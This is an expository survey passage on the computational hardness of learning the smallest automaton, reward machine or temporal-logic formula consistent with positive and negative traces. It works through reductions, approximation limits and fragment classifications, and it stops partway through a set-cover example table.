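# Computational hardness and scaling limits of inferring the smallest automaton or temporal-logic formula

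## Traces, automata, temporal formulas and the search for the smallest fit

In the closely related problems of automaton inference and temporal-logic inference, a program receives recorded sequences of events, some of which obey an unknown rule while others break it, and has to recover the rule. The rule may describe the correct behaviour of a communication protocol, or which runs of a robot count as a success. The answer is a machine with few states or a short logical formula, so that an engineer can read, check and correct it. Much of the demand comes from formal verification, which proves systems correct against a written specification. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing specifications as tedious, error-prone and a major bottleneck for that field.

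Finding the smallest rule that fits the records is hard in a precise mathematical sense, although finding some rule that fits is easy. Existing tools can find the smallest one only when it is a short formula or a machine with few states.

### The coffee task in four notations

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which an agent on a small grid, representing an office floor, must fetch coffee and then reach the office. The task has since become a stock example. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through it on a grid of 12 by 9 cells.

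A *proposition* is a yes-or-no fact about one moment. The errand needs two, c ("the agent is at the coffee machine") and o ("the agent is at the office"). A *label* is the set of propositions true at one moment, and the *alphabet* is the set of possible labels. Two propositions allow four labels (∅, {c}, {o} and {c, o}), and k propositions allow up to 2^k. The full grid also contains mail, decorations and four marked spots, which makes eight propositions and 256 possible labels. An agent that can be at no more than one of these places at a time can produce only nine of those labels. A *labelling function* maps what happens in the environment to the corresponding label.

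A *trace* is the finite sequence of labels from one run. In the run that Parac and colleagues describe, the agent starts beside the coffee machine, steps onto it, steps back and walks down two cells to the office. The trace is ∅, {c}, ∅, ∅, {o}, or ∅ c ∅ ∅ o for short. Coordinates and moves have disappeared from it. A *sample* is a finite set of traces, each with a positive or a negative mark:

| Trace | What the agent did | Mark |
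|---|---|---|
| ∅ c ∅ ∅ o | fetched coffee, then reached the office | positive |
| ∅ | never moved | negative |
| ∅ o | went straight to the office | negative |
| ∅ ∅ o | wandered for a step, then went to the office | negative |
| ∅ c ∅ ∅ | fetched coffee and stopped short | negative |

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and label. It reads a trace label by label and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. The errand requires three states: q0 (no coffee yet), q1 (coffee in hand) and q2 (delivered). Only q2 is accepting. From q0, the label {c} leads to q1 and {c, o} leads directly to q2. From q1, any label that contains o leads to q2. All other labels leave the state unchanged. On the positive trace, the DFA passes through q0, q0, q1,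 q1, q1, q2.

A *reward machine* reads the same labels and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple version with a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of terminal states, a transition function and a function that returns a number for each pair of state and label. For the coffee task, the number is 1 when the label contains o and the agent already has coffee (or picks it up at the same moment), and 0 otherwise. Toro Icarte and colleagues count two states in this machine because they list terminal states separately, whereas the DFA has three because "delivered" is one of its states.

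The machine provides memory, which the task requires because arriving at the office earns 1 on some runs and 0 on others. No reward function of the agent's position alone can express this. If the learner tracks the machine state along with the position, the reward depends only on the current pair and the next move, so standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) applies. Because the memory is finite, no reward machine can express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a cell.

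*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) singles out the reward machines that have final states and output 1 exactly when they enter a final state from elsewhere. These machines are essentially DFAs, so results about DFAs carry over to tasks with a single reward at the end. The paper also notes that several machines can encode the same reward function, because they may differ on label sequences that the environment never produces. On the office grid, for example, the coffee machine and the office are in different cells, so the label {c, o} never occurs and a machine can treat it arbitrarily.

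The fourth notation is *linear temporal logic*, LTL, and specifically LTLf, its version for finite traces. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that refer to later positions in the trace:

- X φ ("next") is true if a next position exists and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later position.
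- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every position from now until just before then.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position. The errand becomes F(c ∧ F o), which means that at some point the agent is at the coffee machine, and at that point or later it is at the office. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, distinguish the "strong" next given above, which is false at the last position of a trace, from a "weak" next, which is true there for any φ.

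DFAs can express more than LTLf. For example, a two-state DFA can accept exactly the traces with an even number of non-empty labels, a language that no LTLf formula can express.

### Two exact problems

A DFA or formula is *consistent* with a sample if it accepts every positive trace and rejects every negative one. The size of a DFA is its number of states. The literature measures formula size in two ways. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, count the nodes of the syntax tree, as do Bathie and colleagues. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, count distinct subformulas, so a repeated subformula counts once. The coffee formula, F(c ∧ F o), has size 5 under both measures. The measures differ on (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), an example from Neider and Roy. Its syntax tree has eight nodes, but it has only six distinct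 subformulas because G q and q each occur twice.

The gap can be very large. Let φ₀ be p, and let each φᵢ₊₁ be φᵢ ∧ X φᵢ. Then φ₁₀, which means that p holds at each of the first eleven positions, has 21 distinct subformulas but 3,070 tree nodes. Size limits reported for different tools therefore cannot be compared without checking how each tool measures size.

The two problems are as follows.

- Given a sample and a number k, is there a DFA with at most k states that is consistent with the sample?
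- Given a sample and a number k, is there a formula of size at most k that is consistent with the sample?

These are yes-or-no questions, but a user wants the machine or formula itself. The difference is small in practice. Neider and Gavran's program, for example, tries size 1, then 2, and so on until it finds a consistent formula, which is as small as possible.

### Consistent answers that memorise the sample

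Without the bound k, both problems become easy. For automata, the answer is the *prefix tree*, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace in the sample. Each label leads from one beginning to the same beginning with that label added, and the states where positive traces end are accepting. The five coffee traces have nine distinct beginnings, including the empty one, so the tree has nine states, plus a tenth for all traces that leave the tree. The automaton can be built in one pass over the data, and it accepts only ∅ c ∅ ∅ o.

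Neider and Gavran construct a formula by comparing traces in pairs. For each positive trace u and negative trace v, they write a formula φ(u, v) that uses a chain of X operators to reach the first position where the traces differ and tests the label there. For each u, they join the formulas φ(u, v) for all v with "and", and then they join the results for all u with "or". Every positive trace passes all of its own tests, and every negative trace fails at least one test in each conjunction.

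Neider and Gavran work with infinite traces, where two different traces must differ at some position. Finite traces add a case, because one may be the beginning of the other. The strong next operator X handles this case, since XXXX true holds exactly when the trace has at least five labels. On the coffee sample, the construction reduces to X c ∧ XXXX true, or "coffee at the second moment, and a run of at least five moments". This formula fits all five traces but does not include the office. It accepts a run in which the agent fetches coffee and then stands still forever, and it rejects one in which the agent delivers the coffee but picks it up a step later than in the record.

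### Why people want the smallest

Neider and Gavran give two reasons for the size requirement. First, a list of the differences between recorded traces overfits, so it reproduces the sample but is of little help with anything else. Second, people have to read the result, and small formulas are easier to understand. They state the second reason as a belief and don't test it on readers, though few engineers would dispute that five symbols are easier to understand than five thousand. Readability matters most when the inferred rule is somebody's goal, because that person must understand what the rule permits before confirming that it is what they meant.

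A counting argument supports the first reason. With m labels and a fixed initial state, there are k^(mk) · 2^k DFAs with k states. For the four labels of the coffee task, that is about 4.3 million DFAs with three states and about 10^43 with ten states, the size of the prefix tree. With more candidates, a wrong one is more likely to fit by luck. If the traces come independently from the same source as later runs, the number of traces needed to exclude lucky fits grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 22 bits for three states and 143 for ten.

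The smallest fit is not necessarily the true rule. The coffee sample requires three states. The traces ∅ and ∅ c ∅ ∅ are both negative, but appending o makes the second positive and leaves the first negative, so they must lead to different non-accepting states, and the positive trace needs an accepting one. Without the run in which the agent never moved, two states suffice. A machine that accepts whenever the number of non-empty labels is even then fits every remaining trace, although that rule is unrelated to coffee. The same problem arises with formulas. XXXX true fits the full sample as well as F(c ∧ F o) does, and both have size 5. Neider and Gavran note that several non-equivalent formulas can tie for smallest, and their method does not rank them. Only a more varied sample, or a person who looks at the candidates, can separate them.

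### What NP-hardness means here

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means within a fixed power of the input length even on the worst input. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For both inference problems, the machine or formula itself is a certificate, because an algorithm can run it on every trace and compare the verdicts with the marks.

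Mascle and colleagues observe that when k is written in binary, a certificate could be exponentially longer than the input. The number 1024, for example, takes only 11 bits to write, while a formula of size 1024 has 1024 nodes. This is not a problem for DFAs or full LTLf, because the memorising answers have polynomial size and the answer is "yes" whenever k exceeds that size. Fragments of LTLf that lack some operators may not be able to express the memorising formula, so for these fragments Mascle and colleagues need a separate proof that short formulas suffice.

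A *reduction* is a fast translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answers. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is *NP-complete*. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard, and Mascle and colleagues prove that the corresponding problem for many fragments of LTL is NP-complete.

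Such worst-case results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every sample, but the samples people collect in practice may still be easier. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. It is NP-complete, but Neider and Gavran point out that modern SAT solvers handle formulas with millions of variables. Their inference program relies on such a solver.

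All of this assumes that P ≠ NP. If the two classes were equal, both inference problems would have polynomial algorithms. In early December 2026, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed P versus NP as unsolved. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that concerns the computation of certain polynomials and does not settle P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, responded by raising his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent.

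The other result bears more directly on running times. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, requires time 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, which is less than exponential but more than any polynomial. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow stresses that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT often multiplies the number of variables. In a later post, he predicts that it will never beat the search method used in practical SAT solvers. NP-hardness proofs do not depend on the refuted hypothesis, so they still hold. Mascle and colleagues write that the exponential worst-case time of the exact tools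 is unavoidable unless P = NP, but NP-hardness by itself rules out only polynomial time, and the 3-SAT algorithm shows that an NP-hard problem can be solved in less than exponential time.

### Fixed samples, questions and demonstrations

Both problems take the sample as given, which Neider and Gavran call *passive* learning. In *active* learning, the program can request more data. In the active setting that Dana Angluin introduced in the 1980s, the program can query a teacher on whether a particular trace is positive ("does coffee after the office count?"). It can also propose a whole machine, and the teacher either approves it or returns a trace that the machine misclassifies. If the teacher answers both kinds of query truthfully, Angluin's algorithm finds the smallest DFA for the rule in polynomial time. The hardness thus comes from being limited to the recorded traces. But few real settings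 offer a teacher who can approve or refute an entire machine.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward function from behaviour, has the same problems when the reward depends on history. The learner must then infer a reward machine or a formula, using the observed runs as the sample. These runs reveal more when the rewards are visible. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) records the coffee run as pairs of label and reward: (∅, 0), (c, 0), (∅, 0), (∅, 0), (o, 1). Each 0 marks the run up to that point as negative and the final 1 marks the whole run as positive, so a single run yields five marked traces.

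Demonstrations without rewards provide much less information. If every recorded run is a success, the sample has no negative traces, and the smallest consistent formula is "true", which every trace satisfies. Neider and Roy therefore call inference from positive traces alone ill-posed. Their remedy is to set a size limit and look for a fitting formula within it such that no other fitting formula within the limit is more specific. A demonstrator's choices can supply some of the missing contrast when the same person acts differently in the same place after different histories. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats the labelling function as unknown, so the program must infer the alphabet as well as the machine.

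## Why the smallest consistent automaton is hard to find or approximate

Researchers usually credit two 1978 papers, one by Gold and one by Angluin, with proving that finding the smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard. However, both papers use a variant of the *Mealy machine* rather than DFAs in the present sense. A Mealy machine attaches its outputs to transitions instead of states, so the verdict on a trace is the output of its last transition.

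Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, explain why the difference between Mealy machines and DFAs matters. In hardness proofs, the labels are abstract letters that don't stand for propositions. For the rule "the last letter is 0" over the alphabet {0, 1}, a Mealy machine needs one state, with a loop that outputs "accept" on 0 and "reject" on 1. A DFA needs two states because its state has to record the last letter.

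A reduction can fail if it is off by one state, because the proof depends on an exact count. Gold's construction turns the satisfiable formula ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ into a sample that some three-state Mealy machine fits but no three-state DFA does, so it gives the wrong answer when applied to DFAs. Two later adaptations to DFAs, in a 2010 textbook by Colin de la Higuera and a 2015 article by Fernau, Heggernes and Villanger, also fail. Lingg and colleagues refute the article's version with an unsatisfiable formula of four variables and six clauses. They give a 12-state DFA that fits the resulting sample, although the proof requires that none exists.

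The theorem was never in doubt, because a much longer 1993 proof about approximation already implied it. Lingg and colleagues proved it directly for DFAs over a two-letter alphabet, and the journal version of their proof appeared in 2024.

The proof starts from a Boolean formula with n variables and m clauses of at most three literals, where each clause contains only plain variables or only negated ones. The task is to find a DFA over the letters a and b that has at most k = n + m states and fits a sample of traces. In the sample, the empty trace and a^k are positive, and all shorter non-empty runs of a's are negative. Any such DFA must then be a ring of exactly k states, where the letter a moves one step around the ring and only the initial state accepts.

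The first m states of the ring represent clauses, and the other n represent variables. Further negative traces force the letter b to lead from each clause's state to the state of a variable in that clause. A second b then leads to the accepting state if the variable is true and to another state if it is false. The sample labels the trace aⁱbb positive if the variables in clause i are unnegated and negative if they are negated. In any DFA that fits the sample, the first b therefore leads from each clause to a variable that satisfies it. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the problem is whether a DFA with 500 states fits the sample.

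### Colouring a graph with machine states

Another reduction, by Chenyi Zhang in 2020, is short enough to carry out by hand. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) restates it with a slight modification. The reduction starts from graph colouring, the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

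The alphabet has one letter for each vertex and one for each edge. The empty trace ε is positive, and each vertex letter alone is negative. For an edge e between vertices vᵢ and vⱼ, where i < j, the trace vᵢe is positive and vⱼe is negative. The table gives the samples for a path through three vertices and for a triangle, which adds an edge between v₁ and v₃.

| | Path v₁–v₂–v₃ | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
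| Positive traces | ε, v₁e₁₂, v₂e₂₃ | ε, v₁e₁₂, v₂e₂₃, v₁e₁₃ |
| Negative traces | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₂e₁₂, v₃e₂₃ | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₂e₁₂, v₃e₂₃, v₃e₁₃ |
| Fewest colours | 2 | 3 |
| Fewest DFA states | 3 | 4 |

Two colours are enough for the path, for example colour 1 for v₁ and v₃ and colour 2 for v₂. The matching DFA has an accepting initial state 0 and rejecting states 1 and 2. From state 0, the letters v₁ and v₃ lead to state 1, and v₂ leads to state 2. The letter e₁₂ leads from 1 to 0 and from 2 to itself, while e₂₃ leads from 2 to 0 and from 1 to itself. This DFA classifies all eight traces correctly, wherever the remaining transitions go.

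In the triangle, no two vertices can share a state. Suppose that v₁ and v₃ led to the same state. The letter e₁₃ would have to lead from that state to an accepting state, because v₁e₁₃ is positive, and also to a rejecting state, because v₃e₁₃ is negative, which is impossible in a deterministic machine. The same argument separates the ends of the other two edges, so the vertices need three different states. All three reject, so the empty trace, which must be accepted, needs a fourth state.

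The argument works for any graph. A colouring with K colours gives a DFA with one rejecting state per colour and one accepting state. Conversely, a consistent DFA with K + 1 states has at most K rejecting states, and colouring each vertex by the state its letter reaches gives a valid K-colouring. So the graph has a K-colouring if and only if the sample has a consistent DFA with K + 1 states.

The problem is hard even though none of the traces has more than two letters and no verdicts are missing. The sample is *prefix-closed*, which means it also contains every prefix of every trace, with its own mark. An observer who sees the rewards has a prefix-closed sample, as in the coffee run, where five rewards gave five marked traces.

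### Few states and many letters

Graph colouring is NP-complete even for three colours, so by Zhang's reduction it is NP-hard to decide whether a sample has a consistent DFA with four states. Angluin extended this hardness result to two states. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) report Angluin's result without a proof in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, citing a private communication from 1988.

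A proof is short. Take any formula whose clauses join variables and negated variables with "or". Use a letter t and, for each variable x, three letters x, x̄ and pₓ. The sample contains these traces:

- ε is negative and t is positive. The initial state therefore rejects, and the other state accepts.
- tx and tx̄ are positive. Once the machine is in the accepting state, x and x̄ keep it there. From the initial state, each of these letters either stays put (read this as "false") or moves to the accepting state ("true").
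- xpₓ is negative and x̄pₓ is positive. The letters x and x̄ must then lead to different states, so exactly one of them is true.
- For each clause, the trace of its literals is positive. The clause x ∨ ¬y ∨ z, for example, gives the trace x ȳ z, which the machine accepts exactly when at least one of the three is true.

A two-state DFA fits this sample if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The difficulty comes entirely from the alphabet, which has 3n + 1 letters for a formula with n variables. Ten propositions give 1,024 letters, enough for a formula with 341 variables.

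If both the number of states and the alphabet stay fixed, the hardness disappears. A program can list every DFA with s states over m letters and run each on the sample. Their number, s^(ms) · 2^s as before, does not depend on the sample, so the running time grows only in proportion to the amount of data. The constant can still be enormous:

| States | 2 letters | 4 letters | 9 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
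| 2 | 64 | 1,024 | 10^6 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 4.3 million | 6 × 10^13 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 10 | 10^23 | 10^43 | 10^93 |

Nine letters correspond to the labels that can occur on the office grid. Many of these machines differ only in the names of their states, but skipping the duplicates divides the count by at most (s − 1)!, or about 360,000 for ten states.

With a two-letter alphabet, exhaustive search takes polynomial time even when the number of states grows with the sample, as long as it grows no faster than about log n / log log n for a sample of n letters. Any hardness proof for a fixed alphabet must therefore let the number of states grow faster than that, as Lingg and colleagues do with their n + m states. None of these constructions makes the three-state coffee machine a hard case.

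Exhaustive search is one of a family of methods whose running time is exponential only in a few chosen quantities and polynomial in everything else. In an earlier conference paper, Fernau and colleagues study such methods for this problem and find that rather simple ones are optimal, though most of these results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its stronger version. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, the subject of Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, refutes the hypothesis and therefore its stronger version, so the results that assume either one no longer rule out faster methods.

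### One uninterrupted run

Watching a single machine run without resetting it produces a sample made up of all the prefixes of one long trace, each with its verdict. Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-complete for such samples, even over a two-letter alphabet. Earlier proofs covered prefix-closed samples (Zhang) and samples containing only some prefixes of one string (Ueno and others, 2013), but not both restrictions together.

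They first replace Zhang's large alphabet with short binary codes, one for each vertex and edge. For each edge and each of its endpoints, the sample contains the endpoint's code, then a block of L zeros, then the edge's code. The DFA must reject at every zero in the block except the last, where it must accept. Each position in the block is a different distance from the accepting one, so no two can share a state, and each block uses a chain of about L states.

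Two vertices can share a chain only if no edge joins them, for the same reason as in Zhang's reduction. L is chosen so that a single chain has more states than all the codes need together. The total number of states therefore determines the number of chains, and the graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when some consistent DFA has fewer than (K + 1)L states.

Dumitru and colleagues join these pieces into one run and put an even longer block of N zeros before each. The DFA must accept after each of the first N − 1 of these zeros and reject after the last. If it ended two of these blocks in different states, it would need two separate chains of about N states, which would exceed the permitted total of N + (K + 1)L. It must therefore end every long block in the same state. Each block thus resets the DFA, which the observer had no way to do, and the argument for separate traces applies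 again.

The construction turns even a small problem like the triangle into a much larger one. With L = 25 and N = 101, the question of whether three colours are enough becomes a run of 780 letters and a limit of 201 states. The prefix tree for this run has about 780 states. So the hardness concerns machines with hundreds or thousands of states, inferred from runs only a few times longer.

The result also holds for Mealy machines. A reward machine that returns a number for each pair of state and label is a Mealy machine, so inferring the smallest one from a single run with visible rewards of 0 and 1 is NP-hard in the worst case.

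Dumitru and colleagues leave open whether one can approximate the smallest machine from a single run. Their construction cannot settle this because every solution must contain the chain of N states, which is so long that even giving every vertex a different colour yields less than twice the minimum number of states. They suggest that algorithms for well-behaved samples are more promising.

The task is also hard when the sample has no negative traces, once the problem is sensibly defined. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) seeks a DFA with at most n states that accepts all the positive traces and as few other traces of length up to 2n − 2 as possible. Two different rules with n-state DFAs always disagree on some trace within that length. Deciding whether the count can stay below a given number is NP-complete, by a reduction from the same restricted satisfiability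 problem that Lingg and colleagues use.

### Settling for a machine that is nearly smallest

Even approximating the smallest consistent DFA is hard. Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the optimum. For DFAs, Ming Li and Umesh Vazirani showed in the late 1980s that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 9/8 of the minimum, unless P = NP. Pitt and Warmuth then ruled out far weaker guarantees. They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent DFA with fewer than opt^k states for any constant k, where opt is the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA.

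This hardness holds for a two-letter alphabet, and even if the algorithm may answer in a more compact notation, such as a regular expression or a *nondeterministic* automaton. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a word if any path through them ends in an accepting state.

The proof starts from a version of satisfiability in which exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true, and encodes it as a sample. If a satisfying assignment exists, the sample fits an automaton with p states in a ring, which advances one step for each letter whose variable is true. Otherwise, every consistent automaton has at least p² states. With p = 101, the two cases are 101 states and at least 10,201. An algorithm that always found a consistent automaton with fewer states than the square of the minimum could therefore determine whether a satisfying assignment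 exists.

To guarantee the gap, Pitt and Warmuth include one positive trace that repeats the same block of letters p² times. An automaton with fewer than p² states must revisit a state while reading this trace, so it contains a loop. The negative traces make the loop at least p states long and let a variable's letters act on it in only two ways, corresponding to "true" and "false". They also exclude every combination of these values that violates a clause. If the puzzle has no solution, some variable must remain undecided, and its letters must lead off the loop. This adds p − 1 states for each of the p or more states on the loop, for a total of at least p + p(p − 1) = p². A more elaborate construction gives p³, p⁴ and so on.

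Let n be the total number of letters in all of a sample's traces. In *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) prove that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that have a consistent DFA with n^ε states from samples for which every consistent DFA has at least n^(1−ε) states. For ε = 1/4 and a hundred million letters, that is 100 states against a million. These figures only illustrate the proportions, because the theorem is asymptotic and doesn't guarantee hardness at any particular sample size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum. Pitt and Warmuth's methods had shown hardness only up to a factor of n^(1/14−ε).

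The theorem can hardly be strengthened, because the prefix tree, which simply memorises the sample, has at most n + 2 states and so is at most about n times the minimum size. In the worst case, then, no fast algorithm can promise much more compression than memorising gives. The result also implies Pitt and Warmuth's for DFAs, because n^(1−ε) is n^ε raised to the power (1−ε)/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. In the example, this power is 3, since a million is the cube of 100.

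Chalermsook and colleagues obtain the large gap by multiplying a hard graph with itself many times before translating it into a sample. Each multiplication widens the initially small gap in the graph problem. Their traces have only about log n letters each. Dumitru and colleagues rule out every polynomial guarantee for prefix-closed samples as well, provided that the sample contains several runs.

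### Predicting without a small machine

Many users only want to predict whether the next run will count as a success. They don't need a small description for this, because a neural network or any other program that makes the prediction would do. Such prediction may still be possible when finding a small DFA is hard. Pitt and Warmuth point out that the rings in their proof belong to a class of DFAs whose verdicts are easy to predict.

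Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, show that under cryptographic assumptions, DFAs are hard to learn even when the learner doesn't have to output a DFA. A hidden DFA accepts or rejects random traces from some source. The learner sees some of these labeled traces and may output any rule that can be evaluated in polynomial time. It succeeds if the rule predicts the DFA's verdicts on further traces from the same source slightly better than a coin toss. A polynomial-time algorithm that always succeeds would break the RSA cryptosystem and factor a large class of integers.

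The proof treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In RSA, a recipient publishes an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message x by computing the remainder when x^e is divided by N. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages of her own choice to produce as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are examples of the decryption function. If she could learn from them to predict even the last bit of a message slightly better than chance, then by an earlier theorem she could recover entire messages.

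Decryption is nevertheless a simple function with the secret key. Kearns and Valiant add to each example a list of repeated squares of the ciphertext, which an eavesdropper can compute without the key. A very shallow circuit can then compute the last bit of the plaintext. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can compute the same function, and an earlier reduction by Pitt and Warmuth extends the hardness from formulas to DFAs. A DFA of moderate size therefore fits all the data, but no fast learner can exploit this unless RSA is insecure.

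The conclusion needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. An assumption weaker than this one is enough if the learner must output a DFA. Chalermsook and colleagues show that no such learner is efficient unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. They also cite work by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao indicating that the standard kinds of reduction from NP-hard problems cannot yield a similar theorem for learners that may output anything.

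*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves that learning a DFA is hard even when the traces are uniformly random binary strings, rather than encrypted messages, which may seem a strange source of traces. This question had been open for more than 30 years. The proof assumes that certain very simple generators, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, produce strings that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random ones. The result still lets an adversary choose the hidden DFA.

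### Typical automata

The evidence is more encouraging when the DFA is chosen at random rather than by an adversary. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) reviews the early results. In work published in English in 1973, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin showed that in a random DFA with n states, traces of length proportional to log n are enough to tell any two distinguishable states apart. There are only polynomially many traces that short, so a complete record of which ones the DFA accepts has polynomial size and determines the machine.

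Freund and colleagues went further in 1997 by letting an adversary choose all the transitions and using coin flips only to decide which states accept. An efficient algorithm can learn such a machine by watching its outputs along a random walk. As in the setting of Dumitru and colleagues, the observer sees after every letter whether the machine accepts, but here an adversary controls neither the input nor the accepting states.

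Less is known about the case where the learner sees only one verdict for each whole trace. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem whether random DFAs can be learned from uniformly random inputs, which Angluin and others posed in 2010 for *statistical query* learners. Like many noise-tolerant methods, these learners use only approximate averages over the data, never single examples. Fish and Reyzin conjectured in 2017 that random DFAs are hard to learn even without this restriction.

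Angluin and others proved that statistical queries fail on random DFAs if an adversary may choose the distribution of inputs. They showed that a random DFA very probably contains a *parity* function, which reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Averages over many examples don't reveal these positions, because every smaller set of them looks like noise. A learner that can inspect noise-free examples one by one can still find the positions by solving linear equations. Giapitzakis and colleagues proved a similar limit without parity, for machines with N states whose hardness comes from the transitions alone, but their construction needs an alphabet that grows somewhat faster than N³.

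Machines that people write for tasks are neither adversarial nor random. In a random DFA, about half the states accept and almost every label changes the state, so short traces can tell states apart. The coffee machine has a single accepting state, and most labels leave its state unchanged. If a longer task has twenty steps in a fixed order and a reward only at the end, the shortest trace that separates "nothing done" from "first step done" has to complete the other nineteen steps, whereas a few labels would normally be enough in a random machine of the same size.

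## Which temporal formulas are hard to learn from examples

A temporal formula combines a few operators, so the search for a short formula has more structure than the search for a small automaton. In *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) began studying whether this structure makes the problem easier in the worst case. They proved the problem NP-complete for three *fragments* of LTLf, sets of formulas that use only certain operators. One fragment has X ("next") and ∧, another has F ("eventually") and ∧, and the largest has X, F, ∧ and ∨. The coffee formula, F(c ∧ F o), uses only F and ∧.

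Mascle and colleagues then determined how hard learning is for each of the 32 fragments built from X, F, G ("always"), ∧ and ∨. They excluded negation and "until", and assumed that exactly one proposition is true at each moment, so a trace is a string of letters such as aab.

### Easy and hard combinations of operators

For a fixed alphabet, 13 of the 32 fragments have a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the smallest formula, and the other 19 are NP-complete. A fragment is hard exactly when it contains X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨.

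| Operators allowed | Finding the smallest formula |
|---|---|
| Any of X, F and G, without ∧ or ∨ | polynomial time |
| ∧ and ∨ only | polynomial time |
| G and ∧ | polynomial time |
| F and ∨ | polynomial time for a fixed alphabet, NP-complete if the alphabet can grow |
| X with ∧ or ∨, and possibly others | NP-complete with two letters |
| F with ∧, or G with ∨, and possibly others except X | NP-complete with three letters |

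In the easy fragments, long formulas are equivalent to short ones. Without ∧ and ∨, a formula is a chain of X, F and G in front of one letter. Repeated F's or G's reduce to one, and any mixture of F and G is true exactly when the trace ends in that letter. Every formula therefore skips some number of steps and then applies one of four simple tests for one letter. For traces of up to 100 letters over a three-letter alphabet, there are 1,200 candidates, few enough for a program to try them all.

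Similarly, F(a ∨ b) means the same as F a ∨ F b, so formulas with F and ∨ can express little more than that at least one letter from a list appears. Formulas with F and ∧, however, can require events to occur in a given order, as the coffee formula does, and the sequence can be any length.

The hard pairs of operators correspond to each other through negation. Swapping ∧ with ∨, F with G, and each letter with its negation turns a formula into its negation, which fits the sample with the positive and negative labels swapped. X with ∧ thus corresponds to X with ∨, and F with ∧ to G with ∨. The correspondence is not exact when negation is unavailable. Over three letters, "not a" becomes b ∨ c, which is longer, so Mascle and colleagues need a different construction for G with ∨.

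### Six short traces that encode a covering problem

The hardness proof for X with ∧ starts from *set cover*, the NP-complete problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. For example, if the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are S₁ = {1, 2}, S₂ = {2, 3} and S₃ = {3, 4}, the smallest cover consists of S₁ and S₃, because no single set contains all four elements.

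The reduction turns each element into a negative trace, with a b at position i if the element belongs to Sᵢ and an a everywhere else. It also adds one positive trace, and another negative trace that ends in b.

| Trace | Mark | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| aaaa | positive | |
| baaa | negative | element 1, in S₁ |
| bbaa | negative | element 2, in S₁ and S₂ |
| abba | negative | element 3, in S₂ and S₃ |
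| aaba | negative | element 4, in S₃ |
| aaab | negative | |

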